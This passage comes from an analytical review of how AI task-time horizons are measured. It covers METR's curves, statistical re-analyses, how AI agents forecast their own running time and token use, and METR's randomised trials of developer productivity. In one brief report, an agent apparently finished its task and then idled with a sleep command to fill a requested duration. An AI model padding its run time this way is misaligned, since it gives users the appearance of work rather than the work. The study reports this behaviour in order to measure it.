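The hazard rate is constant when $k$ = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when $k$ is below 1. Based on Hamilton's analysis, Ord accepts that the rate probably falls. If $k$ were 0.6, a system would succeed at 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard rate. It would succeed at 74% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, compared with 84% under a constant rate.

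The falling hazard could come from differences between tasks rather than from agents getting steadier the longer they work, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks, not from different moments in the same task. If the hazard were constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others, the combined curve would still show a falling hazard, because the longest tasks that a system completes would mostly be ones with a lower hazard. In METR's test on held-out families, the Weibull predicted about as well as most versions of the logistic, so the data don't show which shape is right.

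Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length matter most for the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled these differences explicitly and distinguished two versions of the horizon. The first is the longest task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of typical difficulty for that length. The second is the longest length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks picked at random from all those of that length. The two versions are equal at 50% but differ at 80%, because very hard tasks then lower average success by more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

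Moss first concluded that METR was using the typical definition and so overstating what users would experience. Thomas Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to every task of a given length, including hard ones, which is closer to the random-task definition, and Moss withdrew the claim about METR's method. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also prefers the random-task definition, but his own model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspects that Moss's are so low because Moss's model treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Someone deciding whether to delegate work would want to know the 80% horizon, but these analyses' estimates of it differ by much more than a factor of ten.

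### Is every doubling an equal step?

On a logarithmic chart of horizons, the step from 3 to 30 minutes has the same height as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two steps represent equal progress only if each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI systems by the same amount, an assumption built into the logistic curve.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and the results of 26 AI systems. Their baseline was the shared-slope logistic curve, the better of METR's two versions. In their Model 1, they replaced the straight line relating difficulty to log time with a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several polynomial pieces joined end to end. The spline had to rise or stay level, but its steepness in each range of lengths was fitted to the data. All 26 systems shared one spline. METR had tried splines earlier without improving its predictions,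 probably because it fitted a separate one for each system.

Model 2 adds *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from which students answered which questions correctly. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are tasks. Each task's difficulty is the spline's value for its length, plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself. A task can therefore be much harder than others of the same length, and results from all the systems help identify such tasks. Model 2 also accounts for agreement between repeated attempts, so eight identical results count for less than eight independent ones.

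To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four proper scores. Two of these, the logarithmic score and the Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the result), apply to the whole curve. The other two apply only to the horizons near 50% and 80%. The 50% score penalises a horizon equally for each failure on a shorter task and each success on a longer one. The 80% score penalises a failure on a shorter task four times as heavily as a success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three task weightings, giving 12 comparisons.

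Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12, but much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, all three models gave nearly the same curve, so the re-analysis does not narrow the interval for Opus 4.6.

The main finding is that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises roughly in a straight line above and below that range. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling of human time in the flat range and by one unit per doubling elsewhere. The 3.9 doublings from 2 to 30 minutes then add only 0.39 units of difficulty. A 0.39-unit improvement in AI ability would therefore raise the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, a factor of 15, while the same improvement elsewhere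 would lengthen it by 31%.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat range. Noise in the recorded times would make the whole curve somewhat shallower, but it probably wouldn't flatten a range this wide. A plausible reason is that many tasks of this length take people longer because of extra reading, searching and typing, which are easy for an AI system. The flat range may also reflect which tasks METR happened to write.

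The claim that every doubling of human task time is an equal step in difficulty is wrong for the range that models passed through in 2023 and 2024, but roughly right elsewhere in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's axis, the two sets of points matched almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). METR's points therefore seem to be a good measure of ability on these tasks, and the minutes on the axis are misleading mainly in the 2023–2024 range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, since their model doesn't use release dates.

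It assumes, among other things, that METR's tasks resemble real work and that the recorded human times are reliable. It also can't show how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours. The curve could flatten again there, which would make horizons jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the systems, or it could steepen, which would make horizons appear to stall. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November, so the curve's shape needs checking at those lengths before anyone compares a doubling there with a doubling in 2025.

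### Predicting human time from AI results

If difficulty for AI rises with human time, it should be possible to work backwards, from how AI systems do on a task to how long it would take a person. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, built a method for this, to avoid the cost of timing people on every new benchmark. They use an item-response model in which system $j$ succeeds at task $i$ with probability

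$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-d_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the system's ability, $d_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The method has three steps:

- Fit the model to successes and failures from METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (security puzzles), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (office and professional work).
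- On METR's tasks, where human times exist, fit a straight line that predicts log time from difficulty.
- Use this line to convert the difficulty of any other task into human time.

On METR's tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the log of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This relationship is strong, but an $R^2$ of 0.81 is easier to reach when tasks range from seconds to many hours. If the log times had a standard deviation of 3.5 doublings, predictions would still typically be off by a factor of 2.9.

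The predictions are best tested on benchmarks whose human times were not used to fit the line. On one of these, Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the recorded human time. But they explained only 45% of the variation, which suggests that the tasks covered a fairly narrow range of times. A narrow range would make it easier to predict times to within a factor of two. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out every task that no AI system had solved, because the method can't estimate times for such tasks. These include the long tasks for which METR most needs human times.

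Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE's estimates with direct estimates from two language models. They gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 the task description, some background, and example tasks with times, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. On Cybench, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates covered too narrow a range and didn't separate the longer time bands well, while BRIDGE's estimates followed the bands much more closely.

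BRIDGE's advantage comes partly from having more information. It used many AI systems' results on each task, whereas the language models were given only the task description. A project manager estimating a new task would also have only the description. The Cybench times are also first-solve times from competitions, which record how long the fastest team took. An accurate estimate for a typical expert should be longer, so some of the apparent overestimation may not be error.

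The flat range is a bigger problem for BRIDGE than for METR's chart. If tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, we can't tell them apart from an AI's results. BRIDGE still predicts a specific time because it assumes a straight line. Its predicted times for SWE-bench Verified and GDPval are concentrated around 4 to 15 minutes, in the middle of that range, so they may be little better than a guess that each task takes about ten minutes. SWE-bench's time bands are too coarse to check this, since everything under 15 minutes falls in one band.

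Using the same fit, Liu and colleagues find that horizons double about every six months, and they present this as independent support for METR's trend. The result supports the claim that AI ability has risen steadily across several benchmarks. But BRIDGE converts ability to hours using METR's own human times, so any error in those times carries over into its horizons.

### Horizons relative to human reliability

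People also fail more often at longer tasks. When METR fitted a success curve to its contractors' attempts, the contractors' 50% horizon was about 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5 on the same scale. By that measure GPT-5 was ahead of the people METR had hired, though most readers don't understand a two-hour horizon that way.

This is the case against holding AI systems to a fixed 50%. Extended to tasks that take a working month, the contractors' curve gives a success rate of about 7%. It would be odd to withhold the label "human-level" from an AI system until it managed 50%. An alternative is to find the task length at which an AI system stops being more reliable than people. If the log odds of success are $A - B\log_2 t$ for the AI system and $A_p - B_p\log_2 t$ for people, the curves cross at

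$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{A-A_p}{B-B_p}.$$

For GPT-5, $A$ = 4.1 and $B$ = 0.58, and for people $A_p$ = 2.55 and $B_p$ = 0.39. The curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for 50% horizons over the same period.

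The estimated horizon becomes unreliable when an AI system's success falls off about as slowly as people's does, because the denominator is then close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40 and the contractors had one of 0.38, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That number can't be taken literally, because it is very sensitive to small changes in the slopes. The rounded coefficients give a horizon of about 130,000 years, and widening the gap between the slopes from 0.02 to 0.03 would reduce it to 32 years. METR's March correction alone could shift the slopes enough to change the horizon substantially.

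The choice of people matters just as much. On the fitted curve, the contractors succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 becomes 35.9 minutes. This assumption also changes which model is ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is far behind Opus 4.5 against the existing baselines, with a horizon of 440 minutes, but slightly ahead against the stronger baseline, with 39.4 minutes.

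The stronger baseline is credible because METR's contractors could give up and most attempts ended within eight hours. Their low success rate on 16-hour tasks reflects the conditions of the experiment more than what skilled people can do. Those conditions affect a 50% horizon less because it doesn't use the human failure rate. Comparing AI systems with human reliability is a better way to estimate when they will equal people, but it requires baselines from people with the time and incentive to finish.

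## Asking AI agents to forecast their own running time

An AI agent that divides work among other agents, or has to meet a deadline, needs some idea of how long its own work will take. When researchers ask the leading AI models how long they will take, most of the answers are too long, whereas people tend to underestimate the time their own work will take (the planning fallacy).

### Tasks that take seconds

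Garikaparthi gave four language models 68 short tasks, including summaries, logic puzzles, stories and programs. He used OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o over the internet, and ran two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, himself. Each model estimated how many seconds a task would take it, then did the task while he timed the response.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation of the logarithms |
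|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.03 |

The OpenAI models' estimates were too long, with mean ratios of 4.4 and 7.0. The open models' typical estimates were too short and had almost no relation to the actual times. He summarizes the estimates as 4 to 7 times too long, which is true only of the OpenAI models.

In a second test, the models chose which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the 26 hard pairs, the task labelled as more complex finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these, while the other three models were right about half the time. Garikaparthi concludes that models judge by apparent complexity and have no real knowledge of their own speed.

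This is weak evidence. Someone guessing at random would do as badly as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four models would do that badly by guessing is about 12%. He also picked these pairs because the complexity label was misleading, so a forecaster who relied on complexity would get all 11 wrong and still rank most ordinary pairs correctly. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1.

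In the third test, models finished a task and then estimated how long it had taken them. GPT-4o answered 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 answered 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. These models had no timestamps, but agents usually do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long 23 of their own finished runs had taken. When GPT-5.6 Sol could see the whole session, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. It seems that agents know how long they have worked mostly because they can read these cues, which doesn't help them forecast.

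### Tasks that take minutes or hours

In their main forecasting experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to software projects and AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code. In one session, the agent read the task and forecast how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, it did the task with no requested duration or time limit.

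| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average forecast ÷ running time | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 2.6× | 2.9× | 3.8× |

The averages in the last two rows are geometric means. Much of Sol's error is a constant bias that a user could correct. If its errors are roughly log-normal, dividing every forecast by 3 would reduce its typical miss to about 2.6, the same as Fable's. The other two agents have little constant bias, so a similar correction would barely help them.

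Rounding may explain some of the overestimation. The prompt asked for a number of minutes, but nearly a quarter of the tasks were exam questions, which an agent can sometimes answer in under a minute. An agent that answers "1" for a 20-second run overestimates by a factor of three. Fable gave two forecasts of zero, which suggests that it was rounding to whole minutes.

### Compression or weak information?

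Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also fitted lines to the logarithms of the forecasts and running times. With running time on the horizontal axis, the slope was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. They interpret these slopes as a sign that the agents, unlike people judging durations, don't pull their forecasts much toward a middle value.

But in this direction a calibrated forecaster's slope equals $R^2$, the share of the variance explained, so a slope near 1 doesn't show good calibration. A slope of 0.89 would be consistent with good calibration only if the forecasts explained 89% of the variance, and no calibrated forecaster could have a slope of 1.12.

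These forecasts probably explain only about half of the variance. A rough estimate comes from the published 95% intervals for the slopes, because a slope's standard error depends on how widely the points scatter around the line:

$$R^2 \approx \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+n\,s^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope, $s$ is its standard error and $n$ is the number of tasks. Sol's interval of 0.78 to 1.01 implies a standard error of 0.059, so $R^2$ ≈ 0.79/(0.79 + 0.76) = 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.56 for Fable and 0.46 for Astra.

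Dividing $R^2$ by $\beta$ gives the slope of running time on forecast, which tests calibration. This slope is about 0.6 for Fable and Sol and 0.4 for Astra. If Sol forecasts that one task will take four times as long as another, the first will on average take only about 2.2 times as long. So the agents' forecasts are too extreme, perhaps partly because of noise that averaging several answers would reduce.

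An earlier study in the same paper seems to show the opposite problem. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, and to print a time estimate in minutes as their first line of output. Both estimated roughly an hour and a half for most programs, and the slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 99 min | 72 min |
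| Mean running time | 85 min | 17.5 min |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe these forecasts as compressed, but compression isn't necessarily a calibration error. The correlations in this study were weak, so the forecasts may have explained too little of the variance to justify even these small slopes. If so, the forecasts varied too much, even though they were nearly flat. GPT-5.5 was miscalibrated because its forecasts were about four times too long overall. Opus 4.8 made similar forecasts, but its runs happened to take about that long.

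The agents therefore knew little about how long each particular program would take them. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave Opus 5 and Sol only the task description, then the documentation too, and then a sandbox for trying things out. These additions didn't make the forecasts consistently more accurate, and Sol's forecasts got longer. Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes whatever the program. It couldn't have learned this from the documentation or the sandbox, but it could have from a log of its own past runs.

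The slopes are probably higher on the 222 tasks because those tasks are so varied. An agent can get much of the ranking right just by recognising that a multiple-choice question is quicker than a software project. Calculating a slope within each benchmark would show whether the agents know anything more specific.

In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko sorted tasks into four groups by actual running time and found that forecasts were more accurate for longer tasks. The regression trap would produce this pattern even if an agent overestimated all tasks equally. Garikaparthi's study avoids the trap by using complexity labels. OLMo's estimates were 1.8 times the actual time for tasks labelled easy and 0.39 times the actual time for tasks labelled very hard. This is a real calibration error, because the task descriptions gave OLMo enough information to avoid it.

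### Keeping to a requested duration

Some agents are much better at working for a set time than at forecasting how long they will need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran every task three more times with each agent, adding an instruction to work for the full length of a stated period. The longest period stated for a task was usually 16 times the shortest.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
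|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss when following a request | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Typical miss when forecasting | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |

Astra is the best of the three at keeping to a duration but only average at forecasting. An agent can keep to a duration by checking a clock and working until the time is up, but to forecast when it will finish, it has to predict what will go wrong and when it will decide that the work is good enough. Fable mostly stops when it thinks a task is finished, so when asked to work for 16 times as long, it worked for only 1.9 times as long.

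Giving Astra a time is therefore a better way to know when it will stop than asking it for one, though it may not use the time well. The researchers could classify the transcripts of 158 of its runs. In 14 of these, Astra apparently finished and then paused with an explicit sleep command, and in another 74 it spent the end of the run rechecking earlier work.

### What counts as the running time

An agent's running time depends on more than the task. On 98 matched runs, Fable typically took 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, though the Codex runs also went through a different provider. When the researchers repeated 35 of Fable's Claude Code runs through a reseller, changing only the provider, its typical miss from the requested duration fell from 3.8 to 2.9. A slow server can make a forecast wrong even if the agent correctly predicted every step of its work.

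Parallel agents and retries cause further problems. In 12 runs in Claude Code, Astra handed work to subagents, which can shorten the wall-clock time without reducing the amount of computing. In another run, the container ran out of memory and lost its connection, and Codex kept retrying until the time limit, which a timer would record as a long task.

Asking an agent for a forecast can also change how long it runs. If it writes "90 minutes" and then starts work in the same session, it may treat that number as a target. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko switched to separate sessions for this reason, but they also changed the models, so their results don't show how large the effect is. The effect probably wasn't large for GPT-5.5, which forecast 72 minutes on average and stopped after 17.5. It could be much larger for Astra, which closely adjusts its work to any duration in its instructions.

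Failed runs are harder to interpret. If an agent expects a task to take an hour but gives up after two minutes, it seems to have overestimated by a factor of 30, even though finishing the task might have taken an hour. Some of Sol's apparent overestimation may also come from stopping too soon, though its 30-minute runs are a milder case. Its accuracy on the program-rebuilding tasks was 82%, compared with 97% for Opus 5, whose median run lasted 93 minutes.

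Failures can also make forecasts look too short or accidentally accurate. Garikaparthi gave GPT-4o six multi-step tasks with tools, and it failed four. The failed runs all ended after 609 to 616 seconds, which suggests a ten-minute limit. GPT-4o's forecasts were 11 and 15 times the recorded time on the two successful runs and between 0.4 and 2 times on the failed ones, where they look more accurate only because it got stuck and ran longer.

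A forecast of running time needs a *resolution rule*, set in advance, that defines the measurement the forecast will be scored against. The rule should specify the model, harness and provider, and whether the clock stops when the agent quits or when a correct solution exists. If the clock stops only at a correct solution, failed runs are censored durations and need a score designed for them.

### Forecasting tokens instead

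Token count seems like a better target than running time because it doesn't depend on server speed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could inspect the code before estimating how many tokens it would use. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, and all eight models systematically underestimated their use.

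This is the opposite of the error in time forecasts. One cause is that an agent usually sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the same text counts as input again and again. Suppose each of 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens. The conversation ends up 80,000 tokens long, but the total input is

$$2{,}000 \times (1+2+\dots+40) = 1{,}640{,}000.$$

If an agent forecast the length of the final conversation, its forecast would be about 20 times too low. Rereading can't be the only cause of the underestimates, because the models also underestimated how many tokens they would write.

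Repeating the same task shows how much of the error is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times per model. The run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, although some runs differed by a factor of up to 30. If the variation is log-normal, a twofold range among four runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 in natural logarithms. Even a perfect forecaster would then typically miss by a factor of 1.3. The agents missed by factors of 2.6 to 3.8, so if running times vary about as much as token counts, most of that error comes from something other than chance.

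How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. On about 11% of the issues that annotators expected to take an engineer more than an hour, agents used fewer tokens than they averaged on issues expected to take under 15 minutes. The eight models generally used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. So failures don't always end quickly, and how they distort a forecast depends on the agent.

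Agents' intervals are also too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to forecast the 5th and 95th percentiles of their token use before they started. The range between the two should contain 90% of the results, but it contained 53%. This is a little worse than the students, whose 90% intervals for programming effort contained about 60%.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained a small statistical model on records of past runs. The intervals it forecast at the start of a task contained 82% of the results, but its single-number forecasts were no better on average than those of the best alternative in each comparison, which was sometimes the agent's own forecast. Once a run was under way, the model's errors were 28% smaller. At the start, therefore, the records were most useful for estimating uncertainty, and much of the information about a particular run appears only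 after it begins.

Agents make poor use of that later information. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs, then replayed the beginning of each one to the same model. The model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or say that success was impossible. Because the run was already over, the forecast couldn't change it. The models underestimated the resources needed more often than they overestimated them in all 20 combinations of five models and four environments. On runs that would fail, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget.

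At best, the ranges contained the result about half the time, but Lin and colleagues didn't require ranges to have a fixed probability, such as 90%, of containing it. Their score also heavily rewards narrow ranges. A miss scores 0, and a hit scores 1 minus the ratio of the range's width to the actual amount. A forecaster whose belief is log-normal with a spread of 0.78 would maximise this score with a range that contained the result only about a quarter of the time. The low hit rates are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than those in the TokenCast study.

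Counting steps is another option, but how closely steps track time depends on the harness. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the number of visible events in a transcript with running time. The correlation was 0.91 in Claude Code but only 0.52 in Codex. Forecasting tokens or steps makes sense for someone setting a budget, but someone with a deadline still has to convert the forecast to minutes.

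### Do models answer with human durations?

Garikaparthi suggests that models overestimate because their training text describes how long tasks take people. His best evidence is that GPT-5 overestimated by a median factor of 8.9 at low reasoning effort and 3.8 at high effort. Much of the improvement came because the extra reasoning made the tasks take longer, which brought the actual times closer to GPT-5's guesses.

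But current agents don't simply repeat human durations. On long tasks, Fable 5 and Sol forecast that a skilled professional would take about ten times as long as they would. For a rebuild of LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. Fable 5.1 and Astra overestimated their own times, but their forecasts were only 1.3 to 1.4 times the actual times. If they had repeated human durations on tasks that agents do much faster than people, their overestimates would probably have been much larger.

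A more plausible version is that models start from a human duration and shorten it too little, as people do with an anchor. The token results loosely fit this. If agents overestimated minutes because they overestimated the amount of work, they should overestimate tokens too. They underestimate tokens, so the error may come from converting work into time at too slow a rate. However, the time and token studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

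Correcting the conversion from tokens to minutes should then help. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been, and its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the first five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. Because the two sets of tasks were different, some of the drop may not be due to the feedback. A cleaner test would use the same tasks throughout and tell only half of the agents how fast they generate text. If the conversion is the problem, the agents told their speed should give lower forecasts in minutes but the same forecasts in tokens.

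## Field trials of predicted and realised time savings

People who work with AI tools also have to forecast time, usually how much the tool will save. The saving on a task is the difference between how long it takes a person without AI and with it, but nobody can observe both times for the same person and task. A developer who has fixed a bug with AI can't go back and fix it for the first time without AI. A randomised trial instead randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, then compares the average times.

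### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 issues, which took about two hours each.

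| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the work | −24% |
| Developers' beliefs after the work | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning researchers | −38% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

The interval only just excludes zero, so this is moderate evidence that AI slowed the developers down. The evidence that they saved less time than they expected is much stronger. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 in natural logarithms, so the developers' forecast was more than five standard errors from the measured effect. Even if the true effect were zero, they would still have saved less time than they forecast.

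The economists and machine-learning researchers had a detailed description of the study and were paid for accuracy. They forecast the ratio of time without AI to time with AI, which turned out to be about 0.84. The payment was usually $50 × (1 − error²), with a floor of zero. A forecast of a 38% reduction in time, a ratio of 1.61, would have earned about $20, and guesses of 2 and 10 would both have earned nothing. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the floor makes the score improper, but it can hardly explain why both groups were so far off. The developers, who knew the projects, were less optimistic than either group.

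### Using the forecasts as a control

The forecasts also helped METR to measure the effect. Some issues are much harder than others, and with 246 of them a coin toss can easily give one side harder work. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time issue $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional effect of AI is $e^{\beta}-1$.

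Issues with AI allowed took 34% longer on average than the rest, but developers had also forecast that they would take longer than the rest even without AI (116 minutes compared with 106). Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to correct for this difference lowers the ratio to 1.22, close to the regression's 1.19.

Even inaccurate forecasts can serve as a control, as long as they are related to the actual times and developers make them before the coin toss, so that the toss can't influence them. Halving every forecast, for example, would change $\alpha$ but not $\beta$. In this trial, forecasts of the time needed without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times. If the correlation is similar on the log scale, the forecasts explain about 35% of the variance, and METR would have needed roughly 380 issues to get the same precision without them.

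### Where the forecasts went wrong

Becker and colleagues' totals make it possible to work out roughly how long each group of issues took:

| | AI not allowed (110 issues) | AI allowed (136 issues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast without AI | 106 min | 116 min |
| Average forecast with AI | 82 min | 87 min |
| Average time worked (approximate) | 101 min | 135 min |

On average, the developers' forecasts were about right when they worked without AI. Software projects typically overrun, but these were small jobs in code they knew well. When they could use AI, they took about 55% longer than they had forecast, which suggests they were too optimistic about AI rather than about their work in general. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, gives a similar figure of 56%, apparently by dividing the measured effect by the expected one.

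The developers also had some idea of which issues suited AI. When the issues were split into three groups by forecast saving, the slowdown shrank as the forecast saving grew, and disappeared where developers expected to save at least a third of their time. The groups are small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison like this. Still, a developer who had used AI only on the most promising issues might have avoided the slowdown. In the recordings that METR labelled, developers used AI on about 84% of the issues where they were allowed to.

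A forecast for one issue shows much less than an average over many. Suppose a developer forecasts 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, uses AI, and takes 55. The forecast with AI was too low, but nobody can tell whether AI saved time, because the issue might have taken 50 minutes or 80 without it. The error on each issue reflects both the effect of AI and anything else about the issue that the developer didn't expect, and only an average over many issues can separate them.

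### What the developers believed afterwards

The belief in a 20% saving came from a single exit-survey question, which asked how much AI had changed the time the issues took. To answer it, developers needed more than a sense of how long they had worked. They also had to estimate how long their AI-assisted issues would have taken without AI. Their answers therefore don't prove that they couldn't feel themselves slowing down, though people often cite them as proof.

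Even with perfect records, individual developers could not have reliably told whether they were saving time. The average developer completed about 15 issues, a sixteenth of the total, so the standard error for one developer is about 0.32 on the log scale, four times that of the whole trial. If a developer's true effect were a 19% slowdown, the 95% interval from their own records would run from 36% less time to more than twice as much. A developer who started out fairly confident of a saving would have had little reason to change their mind.

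The developers' average belief moved from −24% to −20%, about a ninth of the way to the measured effect on a log scale. This is consistent with the developers mostly keeping their original opinion. It isn't good evidence that they misperceived the hours they had worked, because their time records closely matched their screen recordings.

Developers may have kept believing that AI saved them time partly because working with it felt easier. One developer told METR that it took less effort, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A person could reasonably accept a somewhat slower tool because it is less tiring, but they might also mistake the lower effort for speed. Asking developers to judge their speed and rate their effort separately, straight after each issue, would help to distinguish these explanations.

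### Self-timed work and quality

Developers timed themselves and counted only active work, including changes they made after another developer reviewed the code. For the issues with screen recordings, METR estimated a 25% slowdown from the recordings' length and 24% from the developers' own times, so self-timing doesn't explain the slowdown.

Waiting for AI output explains only part of the 19% slowdown. It took about 4% of developers' time when they could use AI, and excluding it would still leave a slowdown of about 14%. Developers spent another 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor.

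Differences in quality are harder to rule out. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, they got more done in the longer time. But developers who thought AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation. Developers also spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, which could also be due to chance.

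The trial didn't count reviewers' time. A developer who saves time by submitting AI-written code quickly may create more work for a colleague. Surveys of time saved can have the same omission. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at one company, notes that its question about hours saved leaves out time people spend on colleagues' AI-generated material.

### The follow-up with newer tools

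The first trial measured how early-2025 tools affected experts working on large, mature projects. METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
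| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a saving. The change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the estimates as independent, which is some evidence that AI had become more helpful. But the ten who returned may differ from the six who didn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest a "material acceleration", while the update calls them "only very weak evidence" for the size of that acceleration.

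METR's main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would be barred from using AI on a randomly chosen half of their tasks. 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

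A trial can miss much of the time saved by AI if developers withhold even a few tasks from it. Suppose all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 4% of the time on four in five tasks and 50% on the rest. If developers withhold all the tasks with the 50% saving, the trial finds a saving of 4%, while the saving across all their work is 13%.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speedup. This conclusion depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, since they withheld tasks where they expected large savings. The first trial suggests that they can to some extent. Developers overestimated the average saving, but issues with higher forecast savings had better results. The withheld tasks would therefore probably show larger savings than the submitted ones, but perhaps not as large as developers expect.

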